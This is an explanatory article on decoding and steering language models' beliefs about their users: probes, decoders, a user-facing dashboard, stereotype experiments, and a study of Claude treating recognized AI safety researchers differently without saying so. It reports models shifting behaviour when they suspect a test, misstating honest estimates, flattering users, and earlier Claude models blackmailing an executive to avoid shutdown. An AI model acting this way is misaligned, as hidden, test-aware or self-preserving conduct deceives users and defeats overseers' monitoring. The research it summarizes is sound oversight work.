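# Decoding what language models believe about their users, and using it to monitor and control personalization

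## What a language model's belief about its user is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adapt their answers to the person they are talking to, often by inferring things that person never said. Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model may well treat the user as French and give the rate against the euro. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research lab Transluce, use this example to show how an outsider can tell that the model has made an inference. The model's answers are consistent with one another, so it also answers a question about "the capital" with "Paris". They also change with the cue, and a mention of Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo would have led to answers based on Japan.

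Researchers use the term *user model* for a language model's internal representation of its user, which carries such inferences. This representation consists of numbers inside the language model and is not a separate program. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots should have dashboards, as other complicated devices do, and conjectured that the user model would be one of the two most important things to display. This literature freely uses the word "belief" for a state inside the model that shapes answers as a belief about the user would, without implying a conscious opinion.

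### True attribute, revealed belief and stated belief

A student in Kyoto asks a chatbot for help with a week in Paris, then asks where to renew a driving licence. Her *true attribute* is that she lives in Japan, the kind of fact a survey would record. If the chatbot sends her to a French prefecture, its answer presupposes that she lives in France, and this presupposition is its *revealed belief*. Its *stated belief* is its reply if she asks which country it thinks she lives in, which may be "France", "Japan" or a refusal to guess.

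These can differ a lot in practice. Choi and colleagues asked models directly about the users in conversations from PRISM, a collection of real exchanges whose participants also filled in a survey about themselves. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the participant's reported gender in 26% of conversations when it answered in free text, and in 6% when it had to choose from a list. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 56%. A plausible reason is that the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot also makes it less likely to guess a stranger's gender. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, though two models from one family, scored on different selections of conversations, are weak evidence for a trend.

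Choi and colleagues try to recover the revealed belief because it is the one that matters to anyone concerned with what a model does. A tool that recovered only the user's true attributes would miss the Kyoto student's problem. To find the revealed belief, they add ordinary follow-up requests to a conversation and have a second language model judge which assumptions about the user the answers rely on.

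### When the inference harms and when it helps

Some of the harm is bias, and it can fall on the people least able to notice it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker of English, against 3.61% with no biography. These models are old, and the biographies stated the user's background outright, which few real users do. The last point matters because Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that naming an identity led to more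 refusals for some users, while signalling it through dialect led to fewer.

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, also draws on the user model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated new answers with and without the record of those conversations. A stored profile of the user raised overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Explanations of political topics moved toward a participant's views only when the model could infer those views correctly.

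The way developers train chatbots gives a reason to expect this. Human raters score answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. An accurate picture of the user helps the model score well honestly, by being useful, but it helps just as much with scoring well dishonestly, for instance by giving a wrong answer to someone unlikely to check it. Choi and colleagues list this kind of deception, along with bias and sycophancy, as behaviours that depend on the model's picture of the user.

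But the same mechanism gives a user in Paris the euro rate, which is more useful than a list of every currency. Advice is usually better when it suits the reader's age or country. Choi and colleagues therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, that a personalized behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The rule works in clear cases. A beginner would object if she learned that a model had given her worse code because she seemed unable to spot the errors, but a tourist would not mind learning why he got prices in yen. The rule works less well when the user is content but other people are harmed, since a committed partisan might knowingly endorse answers that flatter his politics. Evidence on how inferred personalization affects people over time is also scarce. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalized models, adjusted answers only to attributes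 that participants had stated, and describes the effect of inferred ones as an important gap.

### Implicit personalization as a causal claim

The term *implicit personalization* comes from *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024). It refers to changes in a model's answers caused by cues about the user that the user never explicitly stated. The paper's opening example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the user is American and means a brown football. If the user writes "colour" instead, the sensible answer is black and white.

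Jin and colleagues turn the idea into a causal diagram. A prompt *x* gives rise to its meaning *s* and, possibly, to a guess *b* about the user's background. The answer *y* always depends on *s*. Implicit personalization occurs when it depends on *b* as well. Comparing the answers that different groups receive cannot settle this, because different groups also ask different questions. The definition therefore relies on an intervention, written do(*B* = *b*), which means setting the background to *b* by force while everything that does not follow from it stays as it was. Implicit personalization exists if there are two backgrounds for which the distribution of answers differs:

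$$P(Y \mid do(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid do(B=b_1))$$

Setting *b* directly would require finding it inside the model, which Jin and colleagues judged in 2024 to be more than interpretability research could do. They instead used a method they call indirect intervention, in which they wrote a question in one style, had GPT-4 rewrite it in another style with the same meaning, and compared the answers to the two versions over many such pairs. The method tends to underestimate the effect of *b*, because the measured effect shrinks if a model draws a different inference from the style than the experimenters intended. A rewrite that accidentally changes the meaning would inflate the measured effect.

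They tested the method on three problems, chosen because they raise different ethical issues. For British and American spellings, where adaptation helps the user, all seven models changed their answers. For essay prompts written in African American English or by second-language English speakers, where a drop in quality would be unfair, they report an effect only in Alpaca, an early open model. But they count any single comparison with a p-value below 0.017 as an effect, and by that rule six of the seven models would qualify. The differences in essay quality also vary in direction. It is safer to treat this case as unsettled.

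The remaining problem was echo chambers. Users professed either a truth or a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4's accuracy was about 89% for users who had professed a truth and 7 points lower for those who had professed a falsehood. Six other models also lost accuracy. The answer may please the user but leave society worse off, so a fully informed user's judgment isn't enough to settle such cases. Jin and colleagues would also ask whether using the attribute breaks a law and whether the wider community accepts the practice after discussing it.

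### Where a belief could sit inside a model

Experiments in the following years tried to find *b* inside the model and change it there, which Jin and colleagues could not do. Understanding these experiments requires a rough picture of what a model computes.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token are its *activations*. A layer contains an attention module, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a small network (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. Neither of them overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in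 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. The running sum is the *residual stream*. Because everything goes into one sum, a layer that processes "Eiffel Tower" can write something that amounts to "French user", and a later layer can pick it up many tokens afterwards, while the model composes its answer about exchange rates.

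What such a piece of information looks like is a matter of hypothesis. The most popular one holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that a vector pointing further along the direction contains more of the concept. Barez and colleagues stress that nobody has rigorously proven this, and that it may hold for some concepts only. Where it does hold, it makes two operations easy. A *linear probe* measures the concept. The researcher collects activations from conversations in which the attribute is known, say French and Japanese users, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the score

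$$w \cdot h + c$$

comes out positive for French users and negative for Japanese ones. *Steering* changes the concept. While the model runs, the researcher replaces *h* with $h + \alpha v$, where *v* is the direction for the concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and then looks at whether the answers change.

A probe covers one attribute at a time. Much of the later research is about *decoders*, which are more flexible. A decoder is a language model trained to take the activations of another model, the *subject model*, as input and answer questions about them in words.

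### Reading and control

*Reading* is recovering the user model from activations, and *control* is editing the activations so that the subject model's behaviour changes to match the edited belief. A tool can succeed at reading and fail at control. For a linear probe with weight vector $w$, adding $\alpha w$ to the activations raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$ whatever the rest of the model does, but the later layers may not use the direction $w$ to produce an answer. Activations hold many traces of a conversation, perhaps including a record that the word "Eiffel" occurred. Such a record could predict the model's behaviour very well in the test conversations even if the behaviour depends on something else.

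In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe decodes and what affects the model's answer, using a probe for whether a statement is true in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations into thousands of components, removed small groups of them, and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only components shifted the probe's output about five times as far as removing the shared ones. A probe for user attributes could likewise rely on components that have little effect on the model's answers.

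Control can also fail by changing more than intended. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), the model's activations distinguished mere compliance with a user from agreement on the facts, but the vector the experimenters added could not change one without the other. The study leaves open whether finer edits, such as to single attention heads, would do better.

Choi and colleagues express the two tests in three measures. Here $h(x)$ is the subject model's activations on a conversation *x*, $\hat{A}(h)$ is the attribute the decoder reads from activations *h*, and $A_{\mathrm{rev}}(x)$ is the revealed belief. An edit replaces *h* with *h′* to move the decoder's reading to a target *a′*, and $A_{\mathrm{rev}}(x; h \to h')$ is the belief that the subject model's answers reveal when the edited activations are in place.

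- *Decoder consistency* is the share of conversations in which $\hat{A}(h(x)) = A_{\mathrm{rev}}(x)$.
- *Control* is the share of edits after which $A_{\mathrm{rev}}(x; h \to h') = a'$.
- *Decoder-control alignment* is the share of edits after which $A_{\mathrm{rev}}(x; h \to h') = \hat{A}(h')$.

Alignment compares what the decoder reads from the edited activations with what the model then does, regardless of the edit's target. The following ten invented conversations show how the measures can differ. The attribute is the user's country, and each edit targets a country other than the one reflected in the model's original answers.

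| Conversation | True attribute | Revealed belief | Decoder's reading | Target of edit | Decoder's reading after edit | Revealed belief after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | France | France | Japan | Japan | France |
| 2 | France | France | France | Japan | Japan | France |
| 3 | Japan | France | France | Japan | Japan | France |
| 4 | France | France | France | Japan | Japan | Japan |
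| 5 | France | France | Brazil | Japan | Japan | France |
| 6 | Japan | Japan | Japan | France | France | Japan |
| 7 | Japan | Japan | Japan | France | France | France |
| 8 | France | Japan | Japan | France | France | Japan |
| 9 | Japan | Japan | Japan | France | France | Japan |
| 10 | Japan | Japan | Japan | France | Japan | Japan |

Before any edit, the decoder's reading matches the revealed belief in every conversation except 5, so consistency is 9/10. The same readings would score only 7/10 against the true attributes, because in conversations 3 and 8 the subject model's belief about the user's country was wrong and the decoder reported that belief correctly. The edits reach their target only in conversations 4 and 7, so control is 2/10. Alignment is 3/10 because it also counts conversation 10, where neither the decoder's reading nor the model's belief reached the target but the two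 still matched.

This decoder would work well as a display for ordinary conversations but would mislead as a control panel, because in seven of the ten conversations the reading switches to the new country while the answers still fit the old one. Low alignment is also a problem for monitoring, because the readings hold for the usual kind of activations and may stop holding once something has altered them. A real example of the pattern is one of the decoders that Choi and colleagues trained, which read user attributes about as well as the decoder it was compared with but steered them poorly.

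A tool that passed both tests would not necessarily have found the one true location of the belief, because several different features of the activations might satisfy both. Choi and colleagues doubt that a model's "true" representation of an attribute is even well defined. They settle for a tool that predicts the model's behaviour across a wide range of edits, including kinds of edits it wasn't trained on.

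## Frontier models treat recognized users differently without saying so

Reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to look for personalization than decoding its activations. Most frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, write out some reasoning before they answer. If a model that believed its user was French reliably wrote "the user seems to be French", a monitor could detect that belief without a decoder. Asking the model directly works badly, as Choi and colleagues found with Llama, but a model might still write things in its reasoning that it would not tell the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on users whom the model may recognize by name in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, which Transluce published in August 2026.

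### An experiment that changes only the user

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes the logged-in user's e-mail address in the text it sends the model with each request. It also keeps memory files, which collect facts about the user over time. Zhong and colleagues used both to present Claude with 280 users, each with an e-mail address and a memory file that gave a name and professional background.

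The users formed four groups of 70. The first consisted of famous people in AI, 23 of them safety researchers. Each had a twin in the second group, with the same employer but an ordinary, invented name. The third group consisted of actors, athletes and other celebrities, and the fourth, which served as the baseline, of invented members of the US public. If Claude treats a well-known Anthropic researcher differently from an unknown Anthropic employee, the employer cannot be the reason. The comparison means little unless Claude recognizes the famous users. When the experimenters had Claude Sonnet 4.6 say what it knew about the user, it recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous ones.

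Every user then asked the same questions, about 100 per task, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. In one task, Claude chose an action in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who is not on the list of recipients, and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In another, it estimated its chance of solving problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In a third, it graded an assistant's answers from 1 to 10. In the fourth, users made requests that sound harmful but may be innocent, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. A second model, which did not know the user's identity, judged whether Claude refused, whether it provided the requested content, and whether it treated the user with suspicion.

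The table gives the average difference between famous AI figures and the general public.

| Task | Model | Outcome | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own behaviour | Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated confidence | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimating its own ability | Claude Sonnet 5 | Estimated chance of success | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grading | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grade out of 10 | −0.11 |
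| Borderline requests | Claude Sonnet 5 | Outright refusals | About the same |

### Small averages, large individual differences

The drops in confidence and grades are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but far too small for a user to notice. Claude also reasoned more often for famous AI figures, by 4 percentage points when it stated its confidence in the dilemmas and by 10 on borderline requests. Their unknown twins produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer and the name both seem to contribute. Fame alone does not explain the pattern, because celebrities from outside AI raised Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points in a rerun of the dilemmas without reasoning.

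Claude's behavior shifted much more for a few people. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's stated confidence fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the general public's average. Claude also reasoned in 25 points more of her trials, treated her borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often, and gave her the requested content 8.1 points more often. For Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of language models, Claude was suspicious 14 points more often and provided the content 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 users by the overall size of their shifts, and eight of the top ten were safety researchers. These figures describe Claude's reaction to a name, and the study found no evidence that any of these people sought special treatment.

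Some of these results are more reliable than others. Each rests on about 100 answers per condition, and chance alone moves such an average by roughly 0.45 points for stated confidence and 2.8 points for suspicion. The drop in confidence for Askell is very unlikely to be due to chance. Suspicion fell by 11 points with her published e-mail address, but by only 3.3 points with an address the experimenters had built from her name and employer, which could easily be noise. This uncertainty matters because suspicion has the clearest security implications, since anyone can type a researcher's name into a memory file. Zhong and colleagues consider the risk low because refusals did not fall noticeably and none of the content Claude provided appeared truly harmful.

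The full study included only tasks that showed an effect in a small pilot. Most of the excluded tasks had clear right answers, such as one where Claude judged whether transcripts contained reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule). The results therefore apply to questions that leave room for judgment, and they probably overstate how much a user's identity matters across ordinary use. Task design can even remove the effect. Telling Claude to grade objectively only narrowed the gap in grades, but three of four detailed grading guides written by other models closed it.

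In the remaining tasks, the effect was fairly robust. Claude became more hesitant on 15 of 21 versions of the follow-up question about the dilemmas, including when asked how likely it was to change its answer under pressure. Zhong and colleagues then compared 24 models from six families: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT, Gemini Flash, GLM and DeepSeek. To keep costs down, they used only Askell and two ordinary names, each paired once with an Anthropic address and once with a Gmail address. Of the 24 models, 22 stated lower confidence with Askell than with the Gmail users, and the drop was significant in 16. No model stated significantly higher confidence with Askell.

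They also tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on all 280 users. The average drop in confidence was about the same as Claude's, and safety-related identities again filled eight of the top ten places, but the order changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, came first and Askell came 45th. Second place went to an invented employee of the safety organization Redwood Research, who had no achievements for a model to recognize. This suggests that either affiliation can matter a great deal or chance determines much of the ranking. In either case, the exact position of any one person means little.

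### What the reasoning contained

Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read Claude's reasoning and flag every passage that mentioned who the user was, concentrating on the users with the largest shifts in either direction. It flagged such mentions in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), and a suspicion that the exchange might be a test in 1.5%. A small check against 74 hand-labelled examples suggests that it misses few mentions of the user. Trials in which Claude wrote no reasoning count as having no mention, so the rate among trials with reasoning may be higher.

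A more serious worry is that Anthropic gives outsiders only a summary of Sonnet's reasoning, and the summary may leave out mentions of the user. The rerun without reasoning is evidence against this as the main explanation. If the shift depended on omitted reasoning, it should largely disappear when Claude does not reason, but famous AI figures still produced 80% to 83% of the original drop in confidence. Most of the effect can therefore arise without written reasoning, and even a complete transcript might contain no trace of it.

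The results differed when the memory file stated the user's expertise. The experimenters invented 32 employees of leading AI companies and varied one sentence about their jobs. When that sentence described work on testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude's stated confidence fell by 3.82 points. For some of these users, Claude mentioned the user in 25% of its reasoning and the possibility of an evaluation in 48%. Switching reasoning off reduced the shift to 1.70 points. Written reasoning therefore seems usable for monitoring when the model's inference about the user passes through it, as it partly does with a job description. Claude apparently doesn't need this step when it recognizes a user's name.

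Newer models also mention the user less in their reasoning. In the comparison across families, the older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models do so in less than 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are below 2%, even though their behaviour still changed significantly with the user. Part of this decline could come from changes in how companies summarize reasoning, but mentions also trend downward in GLM and DeepSeek, which are published models whose reasoning is shown without summaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception among recent models and mentions the user in 63% of traces. The study does not establish which differences in training explain this.

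### Other tests of reasoning as a monitor

Recognized researchers are an unusual group of users, but related experiments find the same weakness elsewhere. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. The attributes belonged to applicants and not to the person using the model. For each attribute they made two versions of an application, one that emphasized it and one that removed or weakened it. Let $D^+$ be the cases that the model accepts only with the attribute, $D^-$ those it accepts only without it, and $D$ the two together. The attribute influences decisions if $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ in size by more than chance would allow. The influence counts as unverbalized if, in addition,

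$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} V(x) \leq 0.3$$

where $V(x)$ is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the attribute as a justification and 0 otherwise. Merely repeating that an applicant is Hindu does not count as a citation, whereas calling religion irrelevant does.

By this test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from religious minorities 3.7 percentage points more often when finances were identical, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair of responses, it called the same debt-to-income ratio disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other. But the models often did cite the attribute that influenced them. Of the model-attribute combinations that the search did not report as hidden biases, 83% were excluded because the model cited the attribute too often. Reading the models' reasoning would have caught many of these influences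 and missed others, with no obvious way to tell in advance which.

A model's reasoning can also be misleading. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one run, the user added that an estimate of no more than 40 million would trigger a donation to a good cause. In its summarized reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised the figure down until it reached 36 million, while claiming that this was its honest estimate. Qwen models often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. These biases come from the model's own values, but a fact about the user can trigger them. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the user was considering OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose the influence.

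Reading a model's reasoning is still useful. In a study of code generation, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), references to the user's nationality were 21.6 points more common in the reasoning than in the final response, so someone who reads only the responses would miss many of them. However, neither the presence nor the absence of a reference proves whether nationality changed the code.

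Even if a model reasoned more candidly, it could disclose its bias only if it noticed it. A drop of 1.4 points in average confidence is invisible in any single conversation, because a statement of 80% confidence looks normal on its own. The drop shows up only when someone asks the same questions on behalf of many users. A company could run such comparisons before releasing a model, without looking inside it, but it would have to guess which users to compare, and few people would have thought to include Amanda Askell.

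### Which belief causes the shift

Even a perfect comparison of answers would not show why they differ. Claude may recognize Askell as an individual, or represent her more generally as an expert who will check its claims. Or it may represent the conversation as a possible test, which is a belief more about the situation than about the user. Any of these could make a model more cautious about predicting its own behaviour, but they would call for different remedies. The twins and the job descriptions narrow the possibilities somewhat, but Zhong and colleagues did not examine activations and leave the mechanism as an open question.

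Anthropic has tested whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* (2026), its researchers returned to a simulated scenario in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Its activations contained patterns for concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers switched these off, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Because the scenario stayed the same, the suspicion of a test had probably restrained the model, unless the edit also disturbed something else. Researchers could settle the question for users in the same way, by switching off whatever represents "safety researcher" and checking whether Claude's confidence returns to normal.

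Only Anthropic can do this with Claude, because a decoder needs the model's activations and outsiders receive only its text. Outsiders could study GLM-5.2, which has public weights and shows similar effects, but the names that affect it most are different, so an explanation found there might not hold for Claude.

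## Linear probes and a dashboard that lets users correct the model

In 2023, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed showing users what a chatbot had inferred about them. Their example came from Portuguese, in which a speaker often has to choose a gender for the person addressed. A user asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal event, and it addressed her as a man. When she mentioned a dress, it switched to feminine forms. The user was Viégas herself, according to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), an article for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. A chatbot might make the same guess about an English speaker without the user ever noticing, because English rarely requires gendered forms of address.

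The switch alone is weak evidence of what happens inside ChatGPT. Viégas and Wattenberg noted that any program that had learned the statistics of enough Portuguese text would probably make the same switch. They guessed that the network contains a "gender" feature for the user and that the word "dress" changed its value. But they called their argument untested, and said they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

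They imagined a plain display with a few gauges beside the chat window, because a cartoon of the user would suggest far more than the readings could support. They wanted it to highlight sudden changes and to show when the model was confused. The screen in a Tesla sometimes shows nearby cars jumping between lanes, which reminds the driver that the car's picture of the road is imperfect. Seeing a chatbot waver between treating its user as an adult and as a child could give a similar warning. They also thought that the chatbot's attitude toward the user might deserve its own warning light, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot told someone, "You have not been a good user."

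Some readings could be accurate and still unwelcome. A coding assistant may estimate a programmer's skill accurately, but seeing that estimate would reassure one person and insult another. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested that a reading should perhaps appear only if it is true, necessary and kind, and they expected that only long experimentation would show which readings meet that standard.

### Probes trained on invented users

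A year later, Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built a working version called TalkTuner, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta with 13 billion parameters, which is small and old by 2026 standards. The dashboard covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each attribute had a few possible values, such as child, adolescent, adult and older adult for age.

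Real chat logs rarely record the user's age or education, so Chen and colleagues used language models to write the training conversations. For example, they prompted a model to write a dialogue with an adolescent user and labelled the result "adolescent". They then trained the probe to predict this label from LLaMa2Chat's activations on the dialogue.

A probe that has to tell more than two groups apart needs a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $c_k$ for each group $k$, and its reading is the group with the highest score:

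$$\hat{k}(h) = \arg\max_k \,(w_k \cdot h + c_k)$$

To steer the chatbot toward group $k$, the researcher adds $N w_k$ to the activations at several layers, where $N$ sets the steering strength. The dashboard shows the user how strongly the model leans toward each value and lets the user override it. An override pushes the model's activations toward the user's choice for the answers that follow.

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For a *reading probe*, they added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of the conversation and collected the activations at the point where the model would fill in the answer. For a *control probe*, they added nothing and collected the activations at the end of the user's last message.

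Reading probes recovered the assigned attributes more accurately, while control probes were better at changing the chatbot's answers, although reading probes could change them too. The difference is informative because both kinds of probe were linear and learned to predict the same labels from the same sort of invented dialogue. They differed in the point in the text at which the activations were collected.

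A plausible explanation is that the added sentence prompts the model to gather its information about the user's age in a form suited to predicting an age as the next word, which makes the attribute easy for a probe to read. A model planning the user's holiday doesn't have to complete such a sentence, so it may not use the attribute in that form. The activations at the end of the user's message are closer to what the model uses when it starts its reply. The comparison doesn't establish this explanation, but it does show that the most accurate probe may not be the best one for steering.

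This also affects the dashboard, which used reading probes for the display and control probes for the adjustments. The gauge for "age" and the control beside it therefore use two different directions in the model's activations, though they look like parts of one mechanism. A user has no way to tell how closely the two directions are related.

### How people reacted

Chen and colleagues then had 19 people, whom Weaver describes as students, converse with the chatbot through the dashboard. They could watch the estimates change as they typed, correct a wrong one, or deliberately choose a false one to see how the answers would change. Participants used the controls to expose biased behaviour. Weaver quotes Wattenberg as saying that the same system gives "diametrically opposed answers" depending only on who is asking.

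Most participants valued the display. Seven said it made the chatbot more transparent, and participants also reported a greater sense of control. Their feelings about the inferences were more mixed. According to Weaver, some felt validated when the chatbot guessed correctly, while others found it eerie or felt watched. One participant spoke of "an uncomfortable element" in being analyzed from behind the screen. Some of the discomfort concerned privacy, since these people had asked for advice and found that the chatbot had been estimating their class and education while it answered. Another participant thought that if the chatbot was going to have a user model anyway, it was better to be able to see and adjust it.

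That last remark comes close to the best argument for the dashboard. Hiding the display would spare users the discomfort, but the model would still make the inference. Still, the study supports a narrower conclusion than its reception might suggest. A trial with nineteen students using a new interface cannot show whether people would still look at it after a month, or whether they would correct errors less obvious than a wrong gender. The users' sense of control is also weak evidence that they had control, because a slider that changed little more than the chatbot's tone might have produced the same feeling.

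The readings were also less accurate for women than for men. The size of this gap is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but a display that is wrong more often for one group leaves that group with more to correct. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) summarize evidence from the dashboard work that the chatbot gave longer and more detailed responses to users it assumed were men than to those it assumed were women. A woman who corrected a mistaken "male" reading could therefore get a worse answer.

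### A readout can become a profile

A display that shows a user what the model infers about her can show the chatbot's operator the same thing. In an essay in *The Atlantic* that Weaver quotes, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagines an AI sales assistant at a car dealership. After some friendly conversation, the model may have a firm and possibly accurate idea of how much the buyer is ready to spend. While that estimate remains in the model's activations, the dealer can exploit it only to the extent that the model acts on it. A probe would turn it into a number that the dealer could store, sell or combine with other records.

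Probes take little compute, and an operator could run them without the user's knowledge. The operator could also read attributes that the dashboard never shows. It could keep a lasting record of an inference about someone's income that would otherwise disappear when the conversation ends, and that record might be wrong. Zittrain proposes that users could ask or demand that operators use the same technique to show them what the models infer about them, and let them correct it.

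Participants raised further objections at a 2025 workshop at the Berkman Klein Center, where Viégas and Wattenberg presented the prototype. Some thought that certain probes captured stereotypes more than insight, and that simple interfaces can obscure a complicated system. Others worried that malicious people could use dashboards to cause harm, or that models might hide their biases under scrutiny. Proposals included giving people access to the traits inferred about them, creating incentives for companies to open their models, and testing on real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

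Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated some of this. A person trying to get harmful output from a chatbot could reword a request until the display's gauges showed a more trusting model. They compared the display to a speedometer, which may tempt some drivers to test how fast the car can go but makes driving safer overall. The comparison fits misuse by the user better than profiling by the operator, because a speedometer doesn't send information about the driver to anyone else.

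In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) built on the 2024 results to make a more ambitious case. They argued that instruments are a step toward controlling complex systems, and that adjustable dashboards could be especially important for children. They also hoped that common measurements would lead to common standards, as speedometers make speed limits workable. That would require measurements that mean the same thing across models and users, which the 2024 probes were far from providing.

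### Separating stereotypes from stated identity

One reason was the training data. When a language model writes dialogue for an upper-class user, it uses details it associates with wealth. If the dialogues often mention yachts, a probe can learn to detect yachts and still score well on held-out dialogues from the same source. Neplenbroek and colleagues made this criticism of the 2024 conversations, which conveyed users' demographics mostly through stereotypes. With such data, researchers can't separate the effect of a stereotype from the effect of knowing who the user is.

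The researchers therefore built conversations in which they controlled both the user's stated identity and the stereotypical cues. A simulated user opens with a greeting that either states an identity ("I am a 16-year-old") or gives no information. The user then makes six rounds of requests, such as asking for advice about a hobby or for foods similar to a favourite dish. The items in these requests are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people and beer with men. The researchers gathered most of the 404 stereotypical items from 141 social science articles and took the character traits from an existing test of bias. They generated 14,000 conversations covering age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, and ran them on three open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

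They trained the probes only on the greetings, which contained no stereotypes. Each probe also had a "no information" class for greetings that stated no identity, so in principle it could indicate that the model had formed no view. If a probe later output "Asian" after six rounds about miso soup and similar things, the stereotypes must have produced activations resembling those for a user who had said she was Asian.

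The probes often detected a stereotyped identity when users had stated none. Gemma's probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of measurements after stereotypically Asian topics and in 7.4% after neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly for the user's race or gender, the models almost never named the stereotyped group. Indirect questions, whose answers presuppose something about the user, revealed more. Llama named the stereotyped group in 34.3% of its answers after stereotypically Hispanic topics and in none after neutral ones. When a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about visiting a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

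These probes reached perfect accuracy on greetings before the later half of the layers, but a greeting that contains the word "woman" is easy to classify. After six rounds of conversation on neutral topics, Gemma's age probe predicted "child" for every user, although nobody had given an age. Its gender probe predicted male or female in about 96% of cases where the correct label was "no information". Llama's age probe predicted "child" about 90% of the time. Gemma may treat users as children by default, but it is more likely that activations late in a conversation differ from those after a greeting in ways the probe never learned to ignore. Comparing the readings with those from neutral conversations removes some of this error, so the differences deserve more trust than the raw readings.

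### When the inference overrides what the user said

A model can use stereotypes to fill in what a user hasn't said, but stereotypes can also compete with what the user has plainly stated. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this with users who stated one identity and then talked about things associated with another. In the table, "probe" is how often the probe's prediction at the end of the conversation matched the stated identity, and "answers" is how often the model's replies to indirect questions named only that identity. The first number in each pair is for neutral topics and the second is for stereotyped ones.

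| Model | Stated identity | Topics associated with | Probe | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | White | Asian people | 100% → 32% | 37% → 34% |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic people | 100% → 24% | 57% → 46% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Men | 85% → 27% | 57% → 27% |
| Llama | Woman | Men | 91% → 55% | 59% → 54% |
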